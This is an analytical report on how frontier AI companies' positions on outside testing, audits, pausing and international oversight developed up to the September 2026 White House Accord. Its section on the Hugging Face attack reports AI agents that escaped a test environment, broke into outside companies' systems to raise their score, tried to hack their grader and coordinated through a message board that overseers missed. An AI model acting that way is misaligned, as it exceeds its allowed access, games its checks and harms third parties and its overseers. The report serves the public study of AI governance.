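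Two weeks later, Zuckerberg endorsed a common approach after all. Following a White House meeting on September 29, he said the companies had agreed to start with internal risk assessments, add external audits and controls, and have their boards review the reports, according to B.T.'s *Zuckerberg om AI-sikkerhed* (2026). He called this a beginning that the whole industry could unite around. The agreement required little change from Meta, since it was voluntary and Meta already used outside evaluators and had announced a role for its board.

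### Musk's referee and xAI's missed deadline

In March 2023 Musk signed a Future of Life Institute open letter that called for a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4 and for regulators dedicated to AI. He announced xAI that July. At the Bletchley summit in November he proposed an independent referee that could observe the leading AI companies and raise the alarm if it had concerns, but he did not ask for it to have the power to stop them.

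Musk's support for California's SB 1047 in August 2024 was more specific, because the bill contained annual audits and fines that could soon have applied to xAI. He described the decision as a tough call. He also had a reason to welcome a bill that OpenAI opposed, because he was suing OpenAI, but xAI would have had to comply with it too.

xAI did less well with a promise it could keep without a new law. When the safety framework it had promised at Seoul fell due in February 2025, xAI published a draft that applied only to future models and said a revised version would follow within three months. The revised version appeared on August 20, more than three months after that deadline. In the meantime, xAI had released Grok 4, its most capable model, without a safety report.

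The delay brought no formal penalty because the Seoul text included none. The final framework contained numbers that an outsider could check, but they were not demanding. One criterion for release was that a model lie in fewer than half of the cases on a test of honesty under pressure.

xAI's framework was still overdue when the company agreed to sign the safety and security chapter of the EU Code, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. It said other parts of the EU's rules would harm innovation and the copyright provisions went too far. In December 2025, it sued California over a law requiring developers to publish information about their training data. xAI has thus been more willing to accept rules on catastrophic risks than rules on disclosing its training data.

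SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026. When Amodei called for slower progress on September 12, Musk endorsed the call only with the words "Dario is right" (Brewster 2026, *'Dario is right'*). He did not say what his own company would slow down or who should check that it had. xAI also joined the White House agreement later that month (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

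### The seven questions

Meta's strongest statements on oversight are the two proposals in Zuckerberg's August essay. xAI made its strongest commitment by signing the safety chapter of the EU Code, though Musk has asked for more oversight than the company has promised.

| Question | Meta's proposals, August 2026 | xAI's EU signature, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects? | The US government, through an agency he did not name; Meta's board | Independent evaluators, with reports to the EU's AI Office |
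| What? | Partly trained models; compliance with Meta's release criteria | The most capable models and how the company manages their risks |
| What triggers it? | Training a new "advanced" model, which he did not define; each release | Mainly a release in Europe, with exceptions for similar models and a shortage of evaluators |
| Who chooses and pays? | The government would use its own staff and Meta's engineers; shareholders elect the board | The company, from evaluators who meet the Code's conditions |
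| Who may publish? | Not stated | The company publishes summaries where safety requires it |
| What follows a failure? | Not stated | Possible fines under the AI Act, or restrictions on the model |
| Can the company withdraw? | Yes, at no stated cost | It can leave the Code, but the Act still applies |

Meta's plan would let officials see a model earlier than the commitment xAI signed, but xAI's commitment is backed by a law. The board is the only part of Meta's plan that does not depend on the government. Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker, but he holds a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace directors who disagree with him.

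## January to August 2026: the return to calls for binding rules

At the start of 2026, Anthropic was asking lawmakers mainly to require disclosure from AI companies, and OpenAI had told the White House in 2025 that federal testing should be voluntary. By the end of July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published plans for outside testing of the most capable models. Each plan would make the tests compulsory, either from the start or once the testers were ready. All three also wanted the United States to lead any international arrangement, whereas OpenAI had proposed a world authority in 2023.

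### The first months of the year

On January 26 Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of powerful AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. But when two Axios journalists asked Amodei what Congress should do, he first asked for a transparency law, according to Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei's Blunt Message to Congress* (2026). Companies would have to disclose which tests they ran and what risks they found, but they would still make every release decision themselves. Anthropic had asked for much the same in 2025.

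Altman returned to the nuclear comparison in February at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He said AI urgently needed regulation and that the world "may need something like an IAEA" to coordinate it, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He particularly wanted a body that could respond quickly as circumstances changed. In the remarks Outlook India quoted, he did not mention any of the powers OpenAI had listed for such a body in 2023.

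In April OpenAI published *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*. Most of the paper concerned jobs, taxes and access to AI, but two of its ideas dealt with oversight. One was to develop standards and a network of auditors, to prepare for a future in which a few models that threaten national security would need audits before and after release. The other was an international network of AI institutes that would share information about risks, coordinate evaluations and respond to crises. OpenAI described its ideas as early and exploratory.

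Three weeks later, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and rival developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". He accepted that the company might have to stop for a time, but did not say who would decide that such a period had begun.

### What Mythos Preview changed

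On June 10, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for more than transparency. The main reason he gave was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that the model found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a project to secure important systems. People could not fix the flaws as fast as the model found them, so an attacker with a similar model could look for the same flaws and exploit them before they were fixed.

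Amodei wrote that Mythos Preview proved AI models had become tools of "global and national strategic consequence". He expected biological dangers to follow soon, and thought serious risks from AI acting on its own might come shortly after. He argued that Congress could take several years to pass a law, and that in that time AI might progress from a toy to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses.

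This account explains why he thought it was time for detailed rules, but it exaggerates how much his position had changed. In July 2023 he had already asked the Senate to require tests and ban the release of models that failed them. In the essay, he largely returned to that request after two years in which Anthropic had campaigned for less.

### Amodei's aviation model

Amodei compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if their makers are careless. His template for a regulator was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify the design of a new airliner before it can carry passengers and can ground the aircraft later if it proves unsafe.

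Under Amodei's plan, a qualified third party would have to test any model above a threshold of computing power for four risks:

- offensive hacking;
- biological weapons;
- loss of human control over the AI;
- automated research that could make the other three worse.

The government could block or deter the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. Amodei wanted the law to limit this power to the four risks and to guard against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

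The testers could work for a government agency, or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. Private testers could start sooner, because the government would not need to hire enough specialists first. But they might be lenient to keep their clients. The FAA has faced a similar problem because it lets manufacturers' own employees do much of its certification work. Critics blamed that practice after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019.

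With the essay, Anthropic (2026) released its *Advanced AI Framework*, a more detailed proposal for a law. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the California, New York and Illinois laws. A company with $800 million in AI revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore be exempt from the Illinois audit but covered by Anthropic's rules. A startup with a much larger model would be exempt from both if it earned $100 million and spent $300 million on research and development.

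Starting within six months of the law's passage, each of these developers would have to engage an independent evaluator regularly. The evaluator would see the unredacted version of the company's latest risk report, test its most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review, including whether it agreed with the company about the level of risk. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise generally publish what it liked, including complaints about how the company had treated it. To discourage companies from seeking out lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases.

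Anthropic was less firm than Amodei about letting an agency stop a release. It listed that power among "possible approaches" and said lawmakers could begin with a lighter system. Its proposal also does not require the evaluator to finish before a new model comes out. In the version it describes, an agency could act if the company had skipped a report or evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked enough time or access, or if the company or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could seek a fine or a ban on further releases until the company had corrected the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use.

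One optional safeguard would require the agency to seek these remedies in court. Another would stop it from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk. Both would protect a company from an official with a grudge, but the second would also stop the agency from acting on a danger that the evaluator had missed.

### OpenAI's test without a veto

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, eight days before Amodei's essay. OpenAI wanted Congress to make CAISI permanent and, once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, to require CAISI evaluations of the most capable models before their public release. This reversed OpenAI's position of March 2025.

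CAISI would recommend ways to reduce a model's risks but could not approve or block its release. The company would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Zvi pointed out in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that it was unclear what should happen if the tests suggested a model was too dangerous to release. As written, the decision would remain with the developer. Publication would put pressure on a company that cared what its customers thought, but it could come too late to prevent harm if the company ignored a warning.

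The law would also set a deadline for CAISI. If the center missed it, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the company could release the model without penalty. This would protect developers from a slow regulator, but it would also let Congress weaken the requirement by underfunding CAISI.

Other parts of the blueprint were stricter. Large developers would undergo annual audits. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine security and the models a company used internally, and would track progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. These assessments could reveal dangers long before a release. OpenAI also said companies should not receive blanket protection from liability, although it had asked for liability protection in 2025.

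OpenAI still wanted the federal law to displace state laws on the same risks. Its plan could have replaced the state audits with federal tests that cannot stop a release, though the blueprint would have kept an audit requirement at the federal level. Anthropic opposed displacing state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as the strictest measures in Anthropic's own framework.

### Washington intervenes

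OpenAI published its blueprint the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). The order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. It disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

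Amodei was grateful for the order but wanted the government to go further. OpenAI called it an important step forward but disagreed about who should do the testing. The White House had put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks, while OpenAI preferred the civilian scientists at CAISI, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). The security agency knows more about hacking than CAISI, but it is secretive and less likely to publish what it finds.

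On June 12, two days after Amodei's essay, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models, and restored Fable 5 on July 1. OpenAI then agreed to release GPT-5.6 first to government-approved partners, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). By July 10 the government had approved both companies' latest models before their wide release. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) said this would have been unthinkable a few months earlier.

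Officials had thus blocked one company's models and delayed another's without the compulsory tests or legal safeguards that either company had proposed. Under the optional safeguards in Anthropic's framework, an agency would have needed a specific violation or a finding of catastrophic risk, and it would have had to persuade a court.

Anthropic still supported regulation after the withdrawal. On July 27 Amodei again called for "mandatory safety testing", along with tighter controls on chips and distillation, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). OpenAI's response was conciliatory. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote that officials were "understandably" testing models before finishing the framework, which they hoped to have in place by early August. But he wanted a consistent and repeatable process, and warned that an undefined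 one would not produce a coherent system.

A company that already faces an unpredictable veto has a commercial reason to want written rules. This may help explain the plans that Altman and Hassabis published in July, but it cannot explain the proposals Anthropic and OpenAI published before June 12, or the interest in audits that OpenAI expressed in April.

### Altman's forum

The heads of the three companies took their ideas to the G7 summit in Évian, France, on June 17. Amodei and Hassabis called for a coalition led by the United States to shape international rules, while Altman proposed an international testing forum. A lunch at the summit produced no binding commitments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that Lehane told reporters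 that countries and companies had been "coalescing" around the idea of a forum for democracies.

Altman described the forum in the *Financial Times* on July 1. It would set safety standards, provide impartial analysis of what AI could do, and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. It could also restrain AI laboratories whose commercial rivalry might lead to "unsafe racing". In the article's Arabic translation, *هكذا يمكن أن نجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي آمناً للجميع*, Altman (2026) wrote that states would become members by keeping the rules, and that companies in those states would undergo regular audits and certification in return for dependable access to advanced systems.

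If India joined the forum, an Indian software company that passed its audit could count on access to the best American models, but Indian companies could lose that access if India broke the rules. Ho and colleagues had suggested this kind of incentive in 2023. It gives countries without frontier developers a good reason to join, but it works less well on the developers themselves. OpenAI does not need a certificate to use its own models, and Altman did not say what the forum could do to a laboratory that ignored it.

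### Hassabis's standards body

On July 14 Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposed an American standards body modeled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. Industry would probably provide most of the money, so that the body could afford expert staff and enough computing power for large tests. In an interview, he said he wanted most of the board to be independent and hoped the body would be working by the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

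The body would choose a set of benchmarks and classify any model that scored high enough as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. Like any threshold based on capability, this would cover a dangerous model that was trained cheaply, but inspectors could not use it to decide which training runs to watch.

At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats, attempts to evade safeguards and signs of deception. Hassabis wanted the body to eventually write its own secret tests, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them. Once the process had proved effective, a model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the American market. Hassabis expected this change to "quickly follow" but gave no date and did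 not say who would decide that the process was ready.

"Up to 30 days" is also a maximum. A developer could submit a model three days before release and still keep to the wording.

Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the plan, and Anthropic's Jack Clark called it "excellent", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Two months later, news outlets reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning such a body themselves.

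### The three plans compared

OpenAI's column combines its June blueprint for a federal law with Altman's international forum, because each covers matters that the other leaves out.

| Question | Amodei and Anthropic | OpenAI and Altman | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects? | A government agency or licensed private evaluators | CAISI and certified private assessors; the forum's auditors are not named | A standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories |
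| What? | Models, safeguards and risk reports, for four risks | Models and safeguards; also security and internal use | Models, for hacking, biological and other serious risks |
| What triggers it? | Crossing thresholds for computing power and company size, then regular reviews | Release of a top model; annual audits and periodic assessments | Release of a model that scores high enough on benchmarks |
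| Who chooses and pays? | The company engages the evaluator; pooled funding and random assignment are options | The government funds CAISI; companies hire auditors | Mostly industry money; a partly independent board |
| Who may publish? | The evaluator, except for confidential information | The company must publish CAISI's findings and its own response | Not stated |
| What follows a failure? | Fines, a ban on further releases or limits on existing models | Recommendations from CAISI; possible loss of access for members of the forum | Nothing stated at first; later, exclusion from the American market |
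| Can the company withdraw? | No, if Congress passes the law | Not from CAISI's tests, once they are law | Yes at first; later only by giving up the American market |

The press emphasized agreement. Axios and Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, both reported that all three wanted a body that could restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. That is misleading about OpenAI, under whose blueprint CAISI would explicitly have no power to block a release. Amodei's plan is the strictest on this point. Hassabis's plan could become as strict, but only after a voluntary phase of unknown length.

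Axios also reported that critics feared such rules would entrench the largest companies. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt most startups. Hassabis's proposal would exempt models below the frontier, but a small company that built a frontier model would face the same review as Google, and Google would help fund the body that conducted it.

### From a world agency to an American-led one

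The authority OpenAI proposed in 2023 would have covered any developer above a threshold, in any country. The 2026 plans would start from American law or an alliance. Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies that shared chips with one another, denied them to adversaries and adopted compatible safety rules. Each country would keep "full authority over its own affairs", so the coalition would have no inspectors of its own with a right to enter a member's laboratories. Amodei hoped the whole world would eventually join, but members would have to reject AI-powered repression, which would keep China out for as long as its government used AI for repression.

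He wrote that governments might need more aggressive measures if AI came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than airplanes. He did not describe those measures, because he thought policy should deal with the dangers already emerging.

An American-led body is more practical in some respects. The United States has most of the leading developers and a market that few companies would give up. Its government also rejected centralized international control of AI in September 2025, and a national law could take effect sooner than a treaty. But other countries would have to trust American testers to be as strict with American companies as with foreign ones.

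Wendy Hall and her co-authors made a similar objection to Altman's forum. They thought the forum was better than leaving each country to improvise, but argued that AI was too important to leave to a handful of companies or a few powerful states. They wanted an international agency and saw that month's UN meetings in Geneva as a chance to start building one. Analysts writing for Brookings (2026) were willing to work with the companies' offer if the G7 made any agreement enforceable.

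SiliconANGLE questioned whether inspectors could check AI work the way they physically examine aircraft and enrichment plants, because people outside a data center can see little of what happens inside it. None of the three plans explains in detail how an international body would check a laboratory that hid its work.

### A pause that others could verify

Anthropic had addressed that problem on June 4 in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They worried that AI might eventually design its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that mistakes in one generation could grow in the next until people lost control. By May, Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, and the company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark cautioned that the eightfold increase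 overstated the gain in productivity, because it measured the quantity of code and not its quality.

Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". Several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped.

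Verifying a pause would be difficult. A satellite can photograph a data center as easily as a missile silo, but the picture will not show whether the chips inside are running an existing model for customers or training a new one. A laboratory that secretly kept training could take the lead while its rivals waited. Favaro and Clark cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that verification is possible, but said that such systems had taken decades to build. A pause would also need rules on what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes, and Favaro and Clark did not propose any.

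They considered stopping alone but rejected the idea. They wrote that one laboratory could stop immediately, but that this would mainly change which company was in front. Anthropic instead promised to research verification, organize discussions with governments and other companies, and publish the results.

Fortune (2026) called a coordinated pause unlikely because three of the main laboratories were preparing to sell shares to the public. It also noted that Anthropic had filed confidential paperwork for its own share sale the week before, and had recently overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI laboratory, at $965 billion. The conditional promise would not require Anthropic to do anything until someone built a way to verify a pause, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do. The promised research is easier to judge, because outsiders can see whether Anthropic publishes it.

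The pause is also hard to reconcile with the coalition Amodei proposed six days later. A pause by laboratories in several countries would in practice have to include Chinese ones, and China is unlikely to admit inspectors from an alliance formed to deny it chips. A supporter of both ideas could reply that scarce chips would give China a reason to bargain, but Amodei did not make that argument.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also supported making a slowdown possible. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote on June 8 that an international organization should make it possible for the world to slow frontier development when necessary. They said OpenAI had "long believed" in such an organization, but the company's March 2025 proposals to the White House did not include the idea. Hassabis wanted his standards body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.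 Federal backing could reduce the antitrust risk of such an agreement.

By late July, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta were asking the US government to help build a plan for slowing down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, Amodei also called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

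## September 2026: the call to slow down, the UN and the White House Accord

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down if other leading developers did so verifiably. On September 12 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI progress had to slow. By the end of the month, he and Sam Altman had addressed the UN Security Council, and six companies had signed an agreement at the White House that left them to police themselves.

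### The attack on Hugging Face

Much of September's debate goes back to an incident that became public in July. While OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills, the agents reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be secure and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Modal Labs, a cloud computing firm. They did this on their own initiative to get a higher score on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents also tried to hack the "grader" that scored them, and that some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed.

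*The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, says that OpenAI had for months been training models with access to what amounted to a shared message board, and noticed this only after the attack. In late September, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. Basu (2026) called the report explosive in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

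Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But most of the companies' promises since 2023 had been about testing models shortly before release, and such tests would have come too late because the agents were running inside OpenAI.

Other companies have had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Meta has also disclosed an incident.

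Altman said the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later told a podcast that the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt to the new capabilities. That month, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed "Pacing the Frontier", the staff statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed it too, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei borrowed the statement's title phrase in his September essay.

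### Amodei's two reasons

Amodei's first reason for slowing down was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since around the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation. In June his colleagues Favaro and Clark had written that recursive self-improvement might eventually happen. Amodei wrote that it was starting across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI.

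His second reason was the Hugging Face attack. He argued that a group of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that in six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asked every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

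The forecast is the weaker part of this argument. It runs from March to September 2027, by which time defenders will have better AI too, and Amodei based it largely on the pace of recent progress. But the case for closer supervision doesn't depend on it. OpenAI's agents had already attacked companies that nobody had told them to attack, and OpenAI had missed their message board for months.

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He did not want companies to stop training models. He thought they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they had an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability and used it for safety research.

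He thought the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Yet in July 2023 he had told the Senate that his proposed tests might cause a substantial slowdown, and that a slowdown might be necessary. The two positions are compatible, since a ban on releasing models that fail a test can be justified even without a plan for the extra time. But he was more open to slowing down in 2023 than his essay suggests.

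### Three steps

As a first step, Amodei proposed that each frontier company admit embedded evaluators, for example from METR. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this step at once, without waiting for its competitors, though the terms of access came later in the autumn. It also asked governments to require the same of other companies.

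In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". The standards were the easier part, because the Frontier Model Forum had been working on best practices since 2023. But an agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly could look like a cartel, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

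The third step, which only governments could take, was for the United States and other democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei described several possible agreements, which the Associated Press summarized in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thought the most feasible was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons. Under a harder one, the United States and its adversaries would test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. The hardest would set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

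Amodei argued that this last agreement would resemble the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles, because each side would reduce the danger while keeping its deterrent. He thought a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". That is plausible if both sides slow down, but a country that slowed down while its rival secretly did not could lose a great deal. Missiles are also much easier to count than improvements to software, and a treaty would first have to define the speed it limited.

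The third step was a change for Amodei, whose June plan for a coalition of democracies would in practice have kept China out. In September he was willing to consider a global body that tested both Chinese and American models. He stressed that verifying compliance would be a serious challenge.

Embedded evaluators could solve part of that problem, because someone with access to a company's internal systems can probably tell whether it is training a new model. If OpenAI and Google admitted evaluators too, each company would have some assurance that the others were keeping to an agreed limit. Evaluators would not help the American government check a Chinese laboratory unless China also admitted them.

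Anthropic took only one of the three steps on its own, the one that gave outsiders a better view of its work. In the essay, it did not commit to a fixed limit on the speed of its own progress.

### Who should do the pacing?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives, objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR has no such power. A law like the one Amodei wanted could supply that power, but until one passes, evaluators must rely mainly on publicity to put pressure on companies.

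Karpf also doubted that Anthropic's moral concerns could be reconciled with its interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when it called for a slowdown, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A coordinated slowdown could protect its lead. Karpf thought that if Amodei had been worried enough, he would have delayed the share sale.

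These are good reasons not to leave the terms of a slowdown to Anthropic, but they don't show that Amodei was wrong about the danger. Letting evaluators in is also risky for Anthropic, especially just before a share sale, because they might find something embarrassing.

### How the other companies responded

Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them too. He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but said the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. His answer was more definite on evaluators than on a speed limit, which competitors might need such an exemption to agree on.

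Elon Musk endorsed the call to slow down in three words but made no commitment for xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg preferred to leave safety to each company. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already proposed a standards body in July that could coordinate a slowdown. Three days after the essay, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on such a body with Google and Anthropic.

*Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) described a rare agreement between competing laboratories on a critical issue, but noted that other forces were still pushing for faster development. The Associated Press named profit, competition from China and President Trump's opposition as obstacles.

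On September 28, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The next day Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He wanted the company to be able to make a confident case that each model was safe. That same day, however, OpenAI unveiled products meant to make AI more persistent and independent.

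Altman also postponed OpenAI's share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions". Karpf thought Anthropic should have made this sacrifice. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so the delay did not have to leave it without money.

The training pause in July and the halted rollout are better evidence than a speech, because a delay costs a company revenue and may let a competitor get ahead. But OpenAI alone decided when to stop and could resume whenever it chose. Outsiders could not check whether it had paused long enough to fix the problem.

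### The Security Council session

On September 23, Altman addressed the Security Council in New York, while Amodei and Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, appeared by video. Altman told the foreign ministers that the moment called for "extreme care". Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, could be a risk to humanity as a whole.

The CEOs of OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted countries to cooperate on safety standards. OpenAI's Sam Altman was more specific, asking for international standards, "accurate and speedy" reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and companies to tell each other about those incidents, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He also said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, which belonged to governments accountable to their people.

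In the remarks ABC News reported, neither man asked for international inspectors. They asked for much less than the authority OpenAI had proposed in 2023, and less than the regular audits in Altman's July plan for an international forum. Incident reports depend on a company noticing what its models have done and being willing to disclose it. OpenAI did not notice its agents' message board for months, so it could not have reported it promptly under any incident-reporting scheme.

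The request may have been small because a larger one had no chance. The day before, President Trump had told the UN that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, much as his science adviser had told the Security Council a year earlier. The United States can veto the Council's resolutions. The administration might accept a channel for reporting incidents, but it would have had to reverse its policy to accept an inspectorate.

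Amodei and Altman both said their companies would slow down if they saw a threat. Amodei promised to slow "as much as necessary" to make each new release safe, and Altman said OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. Yet both companies had released new models in the week or so since they first called for pacing the frontier. They did not break a promise, because Amodei had defined pacing as taking adequate time, and a company can say it did that for any release. A commitment to pacing therefore does not rule out any particular release until someone outside the company judges what is adequate.

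### A channel between Washington and Beijing

Around the time of the Security Council session, Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese computers by accident, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, the channel could help keep China from mistaking the break-in for a deliberate attack.

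The agreement was less ambitious than even the easiest of Amodei's proposals, which was a joint ban on a few dangerous uses. It gave neither country the right to inspect anything in the other. Trump was not enthusiastic about going further. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he said on September 29. He described the race with China as having a winner, a loser and no second place, which leaves little room for the two countries to agree to limit the pace of AI development.

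### The White House Accord

Also on September 29, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for OpenAI. Microsoft was not among the six. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explained that "super intelligence" in the accord means AI in general.

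The one-page text opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and then lists four layers of controls, which Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quoted.

The first layer is internal controls. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and after deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also ensure that its models do not hack or access computer systems "in unintended ways". This last duty is clearly a response to incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Because the monitoring starts during training, it could catch problems that a test just before release would miss. But the companies did not agree on any result that would require them to stop training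 or hold a model back.

Under the second layer, each company must "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that any problems get fixed. The team's power matters because, according to *The New York Times*, OpenAI's executives had received internal warnings and disregarded them. The Accord does not specify what powers the team must have, such as whether it can delay a release against the chief executive's wishes.

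The third layer requires the company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This has the same weakness as the Illinois audit, because a company could pass with monitoring that it intends to catch only the crudest hacking attempts.

The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board. It oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure the company fixes problems. Zuckerberg controls Meta, so the committee's independence there depends partly on his restraint.

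American public companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee of independent directors. Federal law requires those checks and punishes executives who knowingly certify false accounts, which is part of why the system works as well as it does. The AI companies adopted the same structure without those penalties.

They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. This gave xAI, which had not joined the Frontier Model Forum, a place in such discussions. The final provision reads, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." The companies committed to the four layers whether or not that happens.

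### What binds the signatories

The Accord answers the first of the seven questions reasonably well. Company staff inspect first, followed by an outside auditor or evaluator. The outsider inspects the controls but does not have to test a model independently. Monitoring is continuous, but the four layers do not specify a date or event that triggers the outside assessment, so a company could have one every month or once in five years.

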